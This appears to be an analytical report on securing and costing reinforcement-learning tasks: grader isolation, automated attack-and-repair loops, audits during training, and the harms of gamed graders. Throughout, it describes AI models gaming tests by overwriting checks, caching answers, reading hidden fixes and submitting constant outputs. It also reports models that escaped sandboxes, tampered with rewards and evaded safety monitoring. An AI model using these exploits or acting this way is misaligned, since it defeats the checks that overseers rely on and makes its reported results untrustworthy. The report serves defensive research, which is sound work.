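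1. Isolate the grader. The software runs the reference solution and notes which files it creates or changes. After each later rollout, it copies only the listed files into a separate container, where the grader runs. The model can no longer replace the testing program itself.
2. Attack. A model that can read the grader's code gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
3. Repair. Another model sees the successful attack and edits the grader, the task's software or the list of files to copy.
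4. Check the repair. A model reviews it for weakened or altered requirements, saved honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh model must solve the task from the prompt alone. If any check fails, the repairing model gets the reasons and tries again.
5. Attack the repaired version. The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the attacks stop working.

The table shows the results for 102 tasks when Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each. The rates are shares of attempts.

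| State of the graders | Attack success, grader hidden | Attack success, grader visible | Honest solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

When the attacker couldn't see the grader, the gains shrank quickly. Isolation lowered attack success by 40 percentage points. The first two rounds of repair lowered it by about 6 points each, and the next three by less than 2 each. The last ten rounds together lowered it by one point, or about three of the 306 attempts, which could easily be chance.

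Repairs are a poor substitute for isolating the grader. When Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 rounds of repair without isolation, attacks still succeeded 33.3% of the time, slightly more often than with isolation and no repairs. The same isolation software can serve many tasks, so it makes sense to install it before paying for individual repairs.

The later rounds look more useful against an attacker that can read the grader. Its success rate fell by almost 10 points between rounds 5 and 15, but was still 63.1% at the end. A model in training doesn't normally see the grader's code, but it can learn about the grader from thousands of scores, so its success rate might eventually lie between those in the two columns.

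With the grader hidden, the 12.1% success rate came entirely from 18 of the 102 tasks, where attacks worked about 69% of the time. If one of these tasks were used in training with groups of 16 rollouts, a model that tried to game it would almost certainly succeed in at least one rollout per group.

One coding task shows why repeated attacks help. After isolation, the attacker could still submit its own test files in place of the real ones, so the repairing model limited which files the system copied. The attacker then disabled a comparison function that the tests used, and when the repairing model wrote a new one, the attacker overwrote that too. The repairing model eventually put the comparisons directly into the tests, and further rounds closed off ways to skip tests or exit early. In a later trial, Opus 5 failed to hack this grader in three attempts, but succeeded in all three against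 a version that had gone through only one repair.

### What the loop costs

Zeng and colleagues also report model fees for several versions of the method. The attack rates here are again for Opus 5 on the same 102 tasks.

| Method, all after isolation | Fees per task | Attack success, grader hidden | Attack success, grader visible | Honest solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repair after a batch of attacks | $0.24 | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
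| Up to 15 rounds, repairs guided by an attacker that can't see the grader | $0.54 | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Up to 15 rounds, full method | $1.45 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Up to 15 rounds, repairs not checked | $2.08 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The single repair is good value for a developer with very cheap tasks. It would cost $240 for 1,000 tasks, compared with $1,450 for the full method. But the full method's $1.45 per task is less than 1% of the price of a $200 task, so it is easy to justify for anything an expert wrote. Even for a ten-cent generated task, it would add only 3% to the $48 of lifetime compute in the earlier middle case.

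With the grader hidden, isolation and repair together reduced the number of tasks that Opus 5 could hack from 89 to 18. The total bill was $152.59, or $2.15 for each of the 71 tasks that Opus 5 could no longer hack. If we count only the 30 tasks closed by the repairs and exclude those closed by isolation, the price is about $5 per task.

These figures are underestimates because they omit some calls to judging and reviewing models, the preparation of saved solutions and the cost of running containers. They also omit human review. Paying a person $100 an hour to spend 15 minutes reading each task's final repairs would cost $25 per task, or 17 times the model fees. A developer might review only a sample, plus every repair that changes what the task requires.

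Costs and results also vary between collections. On 155 tasks from SETA, the generated command-line collection, the full method cost $1.65 per task. With the grader hidden, it lowered Opus 5's success rate from 90.1% to 35.1%. Half of the tasks were still hackable. SETA is closer than Terminal-Bench to what developers train on, so this weaker result is probably the better guide for generated tasks.

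The fees were $4.42 per task on 53 tasks from KernelBench, which ask for faster programs for graphics chips. Isolation cut the same attack's success rate from 93.1% to 3.1%, and the repairs then brought it to zero, although an attacker that could read the grader still succeeded 81.1% of the time. Speed tests are hard to secure because the grader has to run the submitted program. In one task, the attacker computed a correct answer once and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. The repair gave the program new data for every run.

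### How repairs damage tasks

The unchecked loop in the last row of the table had the lowest attack success rate, but that measure is misleading by itself because a grader that rejects everything has a rate of zero. Without checks, the honest solve rate fell from 93.1% before any changes to 71.2%, and Opus 5 could no longer solve about a quarter of the tasks in any of three attempts. Most of the drop came in the first two rounds, which brought the honest solve rate down to 74.8%. The unchecked loop also had the highest fees.

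A developer would pay for this damage again during training, since rollouts on a task that nobody can pass are wasted.

The three checks overlap, so removing only one did limited harm. Without the saved solutions, the honest solve rate was 87.6%, and without the fresh solver it was 91.5%, about the same as with every check in place. The fresh solver still caught errors that the saved solutions missed. In a task to write an image-classification program, one repair shortened the list of files that the system copied to the grader. All 11 saved solutions passed, but a fresh solution failed because it kept part of its code in a file no longer on the list. The repairing model restored that file to the list and kept its new protections.

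Even the full method lowers the honest solve rate. On SETA, the rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the drop differs between models, a developer should measure the rate with the model it intends to train rather than rely on the strongest model available.

Checking a repair by having a model attempt the task again is difficult when the task is hard. Zeng and colleagues used only tasks that the weak model could solve. If a model normally solves a task 5% of the time, a developer who relies on one new attempt would wrongly reject 95% of good repairs, and 20 attempts would all fail 36% of the time. The developer then has to use saved solutions or pay a person to solve the task, as Dan and colleagues did.

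### Why replaying the old exploit isn't enough

A repair can also block a recorded exploit but leave another way to cheat. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) repaired three tasks in which models could look up protected information. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a model had read the official fix in the project's version history. After the repair, replaying the old commands no longer worked, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven fresh attempts read it.

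After Luo and colleagues removed the copy, four more attempts found nothing, which is only weak evidence that the repair worked. If one attempt in seven would still find the information, four attempts would all miss it 54% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% would take 20 attempts without a find. At the $1 per rollout in the earlier middle case, those attempts would cost $20, many times the model fees for making the repair.

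A repair also has to be made in the right place. Another task named the official fix in a configuration field, but the system that ran the task ignored that field, so deleting the entry would have looked like a repair but changed nothing. The actual repair removed the fix from the container the model used.

Closing a shortcut can also reveal that a task is much harder than its pass rate suggested. In a robotics task, three models had passed by downloading a published description of the robot from different websites. Blocking individual sites would have left others open, so Luo and colleagues cut off outside network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. The task was still solvable, but its old pass rate was almost useless as a measure of how hard it was without the shortcut. A developer should measure the pass rate again before deciding how many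 rollouts to give a repaired task.

### Repairing, retiring or leaving a task

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends heavily on the cost of replacement. At $1,000 each, replacing the 89 tasks that Dan and colleagues discarded would cost $89,000, more than twice the assumed $40,400 in engineers' pay. If mining public code produced similar tasks for 50 cents each, replacing all 89 would cost about $45, and an engineer's time on a single repair could cost that much.

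How hard a task is to repair also depends on the fault. A missing requirement is usually easy to add to the prompt. But if the tests demand an implementation detail of the reference solution, stating it in the prompt would give away the solution, so Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. They also discarded tasks with weak tests, because their engineers didn't write new tests. Discarding tasks for weak tests now looks wasteful for a developer that owns expensive ones, because Rajan's pipeline wrote a verified test for every one of the 23 tasks it hacked in the same benchmark. A developer should still run other correct solutions against such tests before using them.

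Some repairs need an expert to decide what counts as correct. One scientific grader that Rajan examined accepted a map of magnetic properties even when every value was 34% too high. The method that produces these maps normally underestimates the values somewhat, so a stricter limit could reject good work. Rajan fixed the other four loose scientific graders he had found but left this one unchanged.

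Leaving a task unchanged is clearly right when the reported fault isn't real, as with 45 of the tasks flagged in SWE-bench Pro. It is harder to justify when an exploit works. After 15 rounds, Zeng and colleagues' developer could retire the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks that Opus 5 still hacked without seeing the grader, which would leave 84 of the 102. Retiring every task that Opus 5 could hack after reading the grader would remove 73.

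## Estimating what a sound task adds and what a gamed task costs

A developer can look up what it paid for a task and measure the compute the task uses, but it has no comparable record of what the task was worth or how a gamed task affected the model. There is little published evidence on either, and an estimate of either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### What buyers pay

If a developer buys a task for $1,000 and expects to spend $48 on compute, it presumably thinks the task is worth at least $1,048. Strictly, this lower bound applies to the last task it buys, since the earlier ones may be worth much more.

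The buyer also knows that some tasks will be faulty. If it expects a fifth of the tasks to be worthless, the others must be worth $1,310 on average for the purchase to break even.

This bound is weak evidence of the true value. Buyers can overpay, especially in a young market where nobody publishes results. They may also be paying partly for an advantage over rivals, especially in exclusive deals. The price a developer paid for its last batch of tasks also can't settle whether it should buy more. For a ten-cent generated task, nearly all of the bound is compute, so the bound is almost no evidence of the task's value.

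Tasks have uses besides reinforcement learning. Some serve as benchmarks, though a vendor employee told Barber and Denain that customers ask for training environments perhaps 10 to 20 times as often. Developers also save successful rollouts as worked examples for a model to imitate, and one founder said that trailing developers are often more interested in this than in reinforcement learning. A task that the best models always solve can still have some value because their solutions can teach a weaker model.

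### Benchmark gain per task

A more direct approach is to train a model on a known number of tasks and measure how much it improves. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this by training two small models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on public coding tasks and testing them on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model and training tasks | Number of tasks | Score before and after | Gain per 1,000 tasks |
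|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, R2E-Gym unchanged | 3,606 | 47.4% to 62.0% | 4.0 points |
| 4 billion parameters, checked tasks from three collections | 7,500 | 47.4% to 65.0% | 2.3 points |
| 9 billion parameters, the same checked tasks | 7,500 | 56.2% to 65.7% | 1.3 points |

The average gain is a poor guide to what the next thousand tasks will add. Training the smaller model on twice as many tasks, all of them checked, raised its score on this benchmark by only 3 points. Its score stayed at 38.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro and fell from 60.5% to 59.7% on the revised version. The comparison is rough because the larger collection leaves out about 1,500 of the original R2E-Gym tasks and Liu and colleagues also changed some training settings.

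The gain also depends on how well the developer trains the model. When Liu and colleagues penalized long rollouts on the same R2E-Gym tasks, the average score over ten checkpoints was 42.6%, lower than the untrained model's score. A developer who made this mistake could easily blame the tasks.

Gaming can inflate benchmark scores too. In 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, a larger model solved 39 tasks when it could reach the internet and the project's full version history, both of which contain the official fixes. Without that access it solved 30. The difference of 15 percentage points is about as much as the smaller model gained from training on 3,606 tasks. Liu and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark, which exaggerates the gain, though probably by only a point or two.

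To turn points into money, the developer has to decide what a point is worth. At an arbitrary $100,000 per point, tasks in the first run in the table would be worth about $405 each, and those in the last about $127. If the 3 extra points came entirely from the 3,894 extra tasks, those tasks would be worth about $77 each. A leading developer would put a different price on a point for a much larger model, but it can still use the calculation in reverse to find what it paid per point. A developer that pays $1,000 each for 3,606 tasks and gains 14.6 points has paid about $247,000 per point, and can judge whether the gain was worth that much.

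### The share of tasks at a useful difficulty

Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted pass rates of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested an upper limit of about 70%. Training needs groups of attempts that contain both passes and fails. At a pass rate of 2.5%, only 18% of groups of eight contain both, compared with 80% of groups of 64, so the lower limit assumes large groups. At a pass rate of 70%, both still appear in 94% of groups of eight, so the task still provides a training signal. A developer would presumably drop it because the model has less left to learn from it and could use the compute on something harder.

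Liu and colleagues measured how many rollouts were in groups in which every rollout had the same result. Early in training on R2E-Gym, the share was 51.6%, with 35.0% of rollouts in groups that all failed and 16.6% in groups that all passed. The share would have been below 1.5% if every task had been equally hard, but the model could nearly always solve some tasks and almost never solve others. The average pass rate of a collection is therefore a poor guide to how many of its tasks are useful.

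If about 48% of a collection is useful and each task costs $1,000, a useful task costs about $2,070. Screening tasks after purchase can save compute but can't recover the purchase price. Liu and colleagues stopped using a task once all eight rollouts passed or three groups of rollouts in a row failed completely. In a closely related run, this reduced the wasted share of rollouts from 49.4% in the first 100 updates to 19.6% in updates 401 to 500.

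One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become learnable after more training. Tasks at 0% are therefore worth saving for later rather than discarding, provided that someone has shown they are solvable.

Mastered tasks can also become useful again. By step 350, the smaller model had mastered 44% of the 7,500 checked tasks, and it passed a sample of these about 95% of the time. After training only on the remaining tasks until step 500, it passed the sampled tasks about 85% of the time. The larger model showed almost no such decline. A developer training a small model could occasionally reuse mastered tasks, which would be cheaper than buying new ones.

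### How much weak tests reduce learning

Two experiments compared training with weak tests to training with stronger tests on the same tasks. The weak tests lowered scores by several points in one experiment and by almost nothing in the other.

Liu and colleagues report the larger loss. An AI agent read the bug report for each of 17,861 tasks and wrote plausible but wrong fixes. On 5,351 tasks, at least one of these fixes earned full marks. Another agent then strengthened the tests, and every new requirement had to follow from the bug report or the program's established behavior. One task was to make a documentation tool accept whole folders. A fix that recognized only two file extensions and ignored the user's settings passed the old tests, but it failed a new test that configured a different extension.

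*Arctic-SWE* compares training on two versions of the same 4,889 tasks, which differ only in that one has stronger tests. After 200 steps, the model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified. With the original tests, the score never exceeded 55.5% through step 350, so the gap at step 200 was at least 3.6 points. However, most of the paper's comparisons use a single run, and scores from runs with the same settings can differ by about 2 points.

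In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a public set. One version of the training used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise instead. Zhang ran each version five times, having preregistered the main comparison and a 1.5-point margin for judging it before the data existed. On 292 other exercises, the stronger tests gave an advantage of 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The upper bound was also below the margin in two other model families.

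| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 4,889 bugs in code repositories | 250 short exercises |
| Tasks where a wrong solution had passed | All | 31% |
| Gain with the stronger tests | About 11.7 points | About 2 points |
| Loss from the weak tests | At least 3.6 points | 0.20 points, upper bound 0.75 |
| Loss as a share of the gain | About 31% | About 10%, upper bound over a third |

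The last row makes the results look much less contradictory. Zhang's models improved by only about 2 points, so there was little gain for weak tests to reduce. The share of tasks with weak tests could explain most of the remaining difference. If the loss is proportional to that share, Liu and colleagues would have lost about 10% of their gain in a collection where the share was 31%, which is almost exactly Zhang's estimate. The close match is partly luck, given how uncertain both numbers are.

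Zhang's stronger tests also had faults. Of the 2,821 rollouts that passed the original tests but failed the new ones, only 48% contained clearly wrong code. Many of the others failed because a new test was mistaken or used an input that the exercise didn't allow. Replacing the original tests with these could therefore show only part of the benefit of a sound grader.

Liu and colleagues also stopped using tasks that the model appeared to have mastered. By step 250, they had retired 40.9% of the tasks with weak tests but only 29.0% of those with stronger tests. Incorrect solutions had probably passed the tests for some of the tasks retired early, so the model lost the chance to learn those tasks properly. Zhang used the same tasks throughout.

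### Loose tests and reusable shortcuts

The harm a weak grader does also depends on whether the model learns to exploit it. Zhang found no sign of this. The share of passing rollouts that failed the stronger tests was about 15% at both the beginning and the end. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models, though a moderate rise could have gone undetected with one of them. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. On the exercise where the most wrong programs passed, all 55 of them were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick.

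Group scoring helps explain this. It favors wrong programs over correct ones only when no correct program passes, which happened in 12 to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed.

Liu and colleagues saw a very different pattern when they left the official fixes in the projects' version history. In an early training run, the 9-billion-parameter model looked beyond the current version in about 5% of rollouts at step 10 and in 99% by step 200. This raised the average reward by 0.30. Because the same trick worked on many tasks, each success made the model more likely to try it on the next one.

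Zhang cites experiments that support this distinction. Plesner and colleagues found that models tolerate a grader that errs at random in up to 15% of cases, because the errors average out. Egashira and colleagues found that a grader that consistently accepts the same kind of wrong answer can cause anything from slower progress to collapse, depending more on the pattern of the errors than on how common they are.

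A developer should therefore make separate estimates for tasks with loose tests and tasks with a shortcut that works across the collection. A task whose tests are only loose seems to keep most of its value. All 4,889 of Liu and colleagues' tasks had accepted a wrong fix, yet training on them with the original tests still raised the score by about 8 points. On a task worth $1,000, a 31% loss is $310, and Zhang's smaller estimate makes zero a reasonable lower limit for the loss. A task with a shortcut that works across the collection may lose nearly all of its value once the model has found the shortcut.

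The losses are also uneven across tasks. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the rewarded rollouts that failed the stronger tests, though some repairs would be to the stronger tests. An average loss per flawed task is useful for a budget, but it doesn't show that repairing a few of the tasks is worth far more than repairing the others.

### When gaming changes behavior elsewhere

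Gamed tasks may do more harm than lowering a model's scores. Emergent misalignment is bad behavior that appears in situations quite different from those the model was trained in. Zhang and Rajan both cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, for the finding that a model that learns to game its training tasks can become misaligned more broadly.

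Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a more recent model, from its large Opus class, on 80 real environments. In each environment, either a model had gamed the reward during an earlier training run or reviewers had found that a model could. The resulting model tried hard to get high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to do so.

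Anthropic tested the model in simulations where another language model simulated the computer systems. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better.

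This is good evidence that gaming can do serious damage, but it doesn't show how likely that damage is in an ordinary run, because all 80 environments were hackable and a normal collection would also contain many sound ones. The comparison with the untrained version also doesn't separate the effects of gaming from those of additional training. A model trained for equally long on repaired copies of the same environments would be a better control.

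It is also unclear which flaws cause this kind of harm. The wrong programs that Zhang examined looked like honest mistakes, not the deliberate cheating that may drive emergent misalignment. If cheating causes the harm, a test that misses an edge case may do no harm beyond wasted learning. In that case, the developer should apply the harm estimate only to tasks that reward tampering, looking up answers or deceiving a judge.

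On the other hand, Anthropic says that environments that can't be solved without cheating also contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. An environment whose grader rejects every honest solution but can still be tricked could be one of these.

### Whether a cheap fix lowers the harm

The case for auditing is weaker if a developer can prevent the wider harm without repairing its tasks. Anthropic reports that adding training environments that teach good behavior can substantially reduce both gaming and the general pursuit of reward. But a developer has to build those environments too, and Anthropic doesn't say what they cost.

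Inoculation prompting looks much cheaper. The developer uses the training prompt to tell the model to misbehave, so that it behaves better when the instruction is absent. To address gaming, the developer could add a sentence that permits shortcuts. This would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't restore the learning that the model loses when it games a task.

Two works question how far such methods can be trusted. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model could then pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a particular cue appears. In February 2026, Riché and nielsrolf raised a related objection to the evidence for inoculation prompting.

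Suppose gaming causes an expected harm of $500 per flawed task, and a mitigation appears to remove 90% of it, leaving $50. If the mitigation only concealed half of the harm it appeared to remove, $275 remains. A developer should therefore test the mitigated model in settings that resemble its training environments, because a cue learned in training is most likely to appear there.

### What the summer 2026 pauses suggest about scale

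In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training after their models attacked real computer systems. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and came after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic says it paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for those models.

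Neither company has published what its pause cost. OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research and development compute in 2026 comes to about $365 million per week. If a two-week pause left a tenth of that compute idle, the direct cost was about $73 million. The cost was lower if OpenAI moved the hardware to other work, and may have been much higher if the pause delayed a product. Two weeks is a low estimate for some of the work, since OpenAI said a significant number of workloads involving its Astra models remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

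No public source shows that flawed tasks bought from vendors caused these incidents. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened during evaluations, not training. An outside partner had built the evaluations, and a misconfiguration had left internet access open, which was a failure of isolation rather than grading. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the company paused some training so it could install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

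The evidence for a less direct link is mixed. In August, Anthropic hypothesized that the incidents were at least partly related to its failure to remove every flawed training environment. It didn't say whether any of those environments came from vendors, and it explicitly said they weren't the only cause. In a later assessment of four incidents, Anthropic found no definitive root cause. One of the main problems was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding this reasoning.

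Anthropic also describes two smaller costs that are much more clearly connected to flawed environments. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of gaming. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer, and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward for honesty. If the run used 10,000 GPUs, which is a guess, three days at $2.40 per GPU-hour cost about $1.7 million.

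In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It flagged over 10% for problems such as gaming, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only after repair. If 100 people each spent 160 hours on this work at $100 an hour, it would have cost $1.6 million. Gaming accounts for only part of that cost, since the company was also trying to stop accidental training on the model's private reasoning.

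These two episodes are a better starting point than the summer pauses for estimating the cost of an ordinary bad outcome, because their causes are known. Axios also reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That shouldn't count as a cost of gaming, because Anthropic says the move was part of a security effort that began in April, and that most teams had finished by early summer.

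### Dividing a shared harm among flawed tasks

A cost model that counts in tasks needs a harm per task, but a damaged model is a harm to the whole run. The simplest solution is to divide it equally:

harm per flawed task = chance of the bad outcome × its cost ÷ number of flawed tasks

Suppose a bad outcome costs $100 million and a training run has a 1% chance of causing it through gaming. The expected harm is $1 million. If 2,000 of the run's 10,000 tasks are hackable, each hackable task accounts for $500 of that harm. The figure would be $50 if the chance were 0.1%, and $5,000 if it were 10%. Nobody has measured this chance, so the result is little more than a guess.

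Dividing the expected loss equally among flawed tasks works reasonably well if each task has a small, independent chance of causing the harm and the total chance stays low. It fails when the total chance is high. Suppose each of the 2,000 flawed tasks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the $100 million outcome. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or 86%. Equal division therefore assigns about $43,000 to each task, but repairing a single task reduces the expected loss by only about $13,500, because one of the other 1,999 would probably cause the outcome anyway. Once only 200 flawed tasks remain, repairing one reduces the expected loss by about $82,000, six times as much as the first repair.

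Equal division is less accurate when the harm has a threshold. If the earlier $1 million of expected harm arises only when the collection contains more than 500 hackable tasks, an audit that repairs 1,000 of the 2,000 doesn't reduce that harm, though it would be worth $500,000 under equal division. A second audit that repairs another 600 removes the entire $1 million, but would be worth only $300,000 under equal division. A developer that judged the first audit by its actual effect would wrongly conclude that audits don't work.

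Equal division can be reasonable again if the threshold is unknown. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 2,000 flawed tasks, each repair reduces the expected harm by the same $500. But the evidence is too limited to support that assumption. Anthropic tested a collection in which every environment was hackable. Similar runs with 5%, 10% and 20% hackable environments would show whether the harm rises steadily or appears suddenly.

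A count of flawed tasks can also mislead when the tasks share one fault, such as the version history that Liu and colleagues left accessible. Repairing half of them would still leave the model plenty of chances to learn to exploit the fault, but dividing the harm equally would give each task a small share and treat its repair as a separate decision.

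## Choosing when to audit and who should do it

Flaws are cheapest to deal with before a developer accepts a task, but many show up only once a model trains on it. The developer therefore needs checks at several stages, and a vendor can do some of the early ones.

### What a missed flaw costs at each stage

The table uses a $1,000 task and the $48 of compute from the earlier middle case. It counts only what the developer loses between that check and the next.

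| Time of the check | What the developer can examine | Loss from a missed flaw | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before accepting the task | The prompt, grader and reference solution, and attacks on a sample | The $1,000 price | About 30 cents per task in model fees, plus human review |
| Before the training run | Also how its own model performs with its own software | Up to $48 of compute, and a share of any wider harm | About $1.45 per task for automatic repair, or $1 per trial rollout |
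| During the run | Also what the model has learned to do | The remaining compute, and any training the developer has to discard | Rises with the number of rollouts checked |

Before accepting a faulty task, the developer can ask the vendor to fix or replace it. Afterwards, the developer usually has to pay for the repair or write off the price. Once training has started, the loss may extend beyond that task. Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, which cost about $1.7 million by the earlier guess. That would pay for automatic repair of more than a million tasks, though such repair might not have caught the cause.

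Some faults appear only when many rollouts run at once. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W describes a simulated customer database that returns data several minutes old when it is busy. A model that makes a sensible decision from the old data gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Testing one rollout at a time before purchase would probably miss this, so the test before the training run should put the environment under a realistic load. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, recommends fixing the environment first if it causes more than 5% of rollouts to fail. That threshold is a rule of thumb from experience and has not been tested by experiment.

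Trial rollouts also miss shortcuts that the model rarely takes. If a model finds a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, there is an 85% chance that it won't appear in any of 16 trial rollouts of a task. If 1,000 tasks share the shortcut, one training pass with 16 rollouts per task will contain about 160 examples of it, and training can reinforce each one.

### What the audits before Avalon-M1 missed

*Avalon-M1*, by Zarov, Course and colleagues at General Reasoning (2026), contains the most detailed public record of faults found during a run. The company trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments and about 2.2 million tasks. It audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. If each environment has its own repository, more than three-quarters of them needed at least one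 fix.

Every one to three days, the team extracted records from 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions. They looked for impossible events, such as a session with two final results, and suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files. They also measured how many sessions ended in crashes. Another warning sign was a large group of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that one constant answer earned much of the reward. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did.

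Some of the faults would have been hard to foresee. One environment asked for a C compiler and tested it on programs the agents could see. To catch stored answers, the grader also tested altered copies, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. An agent ran an existing compiler on the visible programs and stored the results in a table that ignored variable names and spacing. The table worked for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest submission.

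A simple check before launch could have found other flaws. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a program format, a submission that printed "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. Before training, a developer can submit an empty answer and a few constant answers to every grader, which takes only a few grading runs per grader. Zarov and colleagues now use tests that require such submissions to score close to zero.

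The 305 fixes addressed both gaming and other problems. The most common gaming fault, in 60 environments, was showing the model part of the answer, for instance by naming the hidden tests in the feedback it gets. Fixes were also needed in 49 environments for failures that ended sessions, and in 34 for wrong grades or broken tasks. Another 23 needed fixes for problems such as blocking honest work, which new protections can cause.

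Fixes to an environment also need checking during the run. After the team removed later changes from the version history in one coding environment, the agent downloaded the repository or the official fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

The early audits may still have been useful. Zarov and colleagues don't report how many faults those audits caught, and they added some environments after the run had started. Some faults also arose because several agents were working in one environment at the same time. But an environment that passes an audit before training clearly still needs checking during the run, so a developer should reserve money and staff for repeated checks.

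Those checks can be cheap per task if many tasks share an environment. General Reasoning doesn't report how much labor its 305 fixes took, but if each took four hours at $100 an hour, they would have cost $122,000, or about $830 per environment but 6 cents per task. If each environment had only one task, the same work would have cost about $830 per task.

### Checking only some of the passing rollouts

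Reading a few sessions can reveal a fault, but training keeps rewarding the model for exploiting it until someone fixes it. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead correct the rewards of some rollouts before the model learns from them. They use a cheap grader on every rollout and a stronger grader on a limited number.

In the main experiment, a model solves programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. The cheap grader runs any testing function the model supplies, so the model can pass by writing its own easy test. The stronger grader runs the real tests. Each training step uses 16 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem.

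1. The cheap grader scores all 256 rollouts. A pass earns 3.5, and a failure that at least compiles earns 0.5.
2. The software sorts the groups by their number of passes. It ignores groups with no passes and starts with the group that has the fewest.
3. It sends all the passing rollouts in that group to the stronger grader, then moves to the next group, until it has checked about a third of the step's passes. A random draw decides whether to check the group that would exceed the limit, so the average spending stays on budget.
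4. If a rollout fails the stronger grader, its reward drops from 3.5 to −2.5. Unchecked passes keep their 3.5.
5. The model trains on the corrected rewards.

Starting the audit with the groups that have the fewest passes targets the rollouts that training would reinforce most. This version of GRPO divides advantages by the spread of the group's scores, so a gamed rollout that is the only pass among 16 gets an advantage of 3.75. If 12 of the 16 pass, each passing rollout gets only 0.56, and checking them takes 12 calls to the stronger grader instead of one.

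Li and colleagues compared this order with two random ones, using the same penalty and limit of a third of the passes. They did three training runs for each method, each with a different random seed.

| How the software chose what to check | Gamed rollouts in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Close to zero |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| Single passing rollouts at random | 46–56% |
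| No checks | 53% |

When auditing in order of fewest passes first, gaming fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many checks as either random method. Gamed rollouts count as passes until the stronger grader catches them, so as gaming disappeared, the number of passes fell and the budget fell with it.

### Why the penalty matters

The penalty for a caught rollout mattered at least as much as the order. Suppose four rollouts in a group of 16 game the task and the other 12 fail. Without an audit, the average reward is 1.25, so the gamed rollouts are 2.25 above it and the failures 0.75 below. If an audit lowers the gamed rollouts' reward to 0.5, the same as the failures, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If it lowers their reward to −2.5 instead, the average is −0.25, which puts the gamed rollouts 2.25 below it and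 the failures 0.75 above. The update then discourages gaming as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

Removing the reward for caught rollouts isn't enough when many gamed rollouts go unchecked, because training continues to reinforce the unchecked ones. Li and colleagues gave caught rollouts a reward of 0.5 and checked the eight groups with the fewest passes in each step. Late gaming was 46%, no better than the 42% from checking eight random groups. Changing the reward for caught rollouts to −2.5 reduced gaming to 0.04% with the same selection rule. With the 0.5 reward, even checking every pass left between 1% and 21% gaming in three runs.

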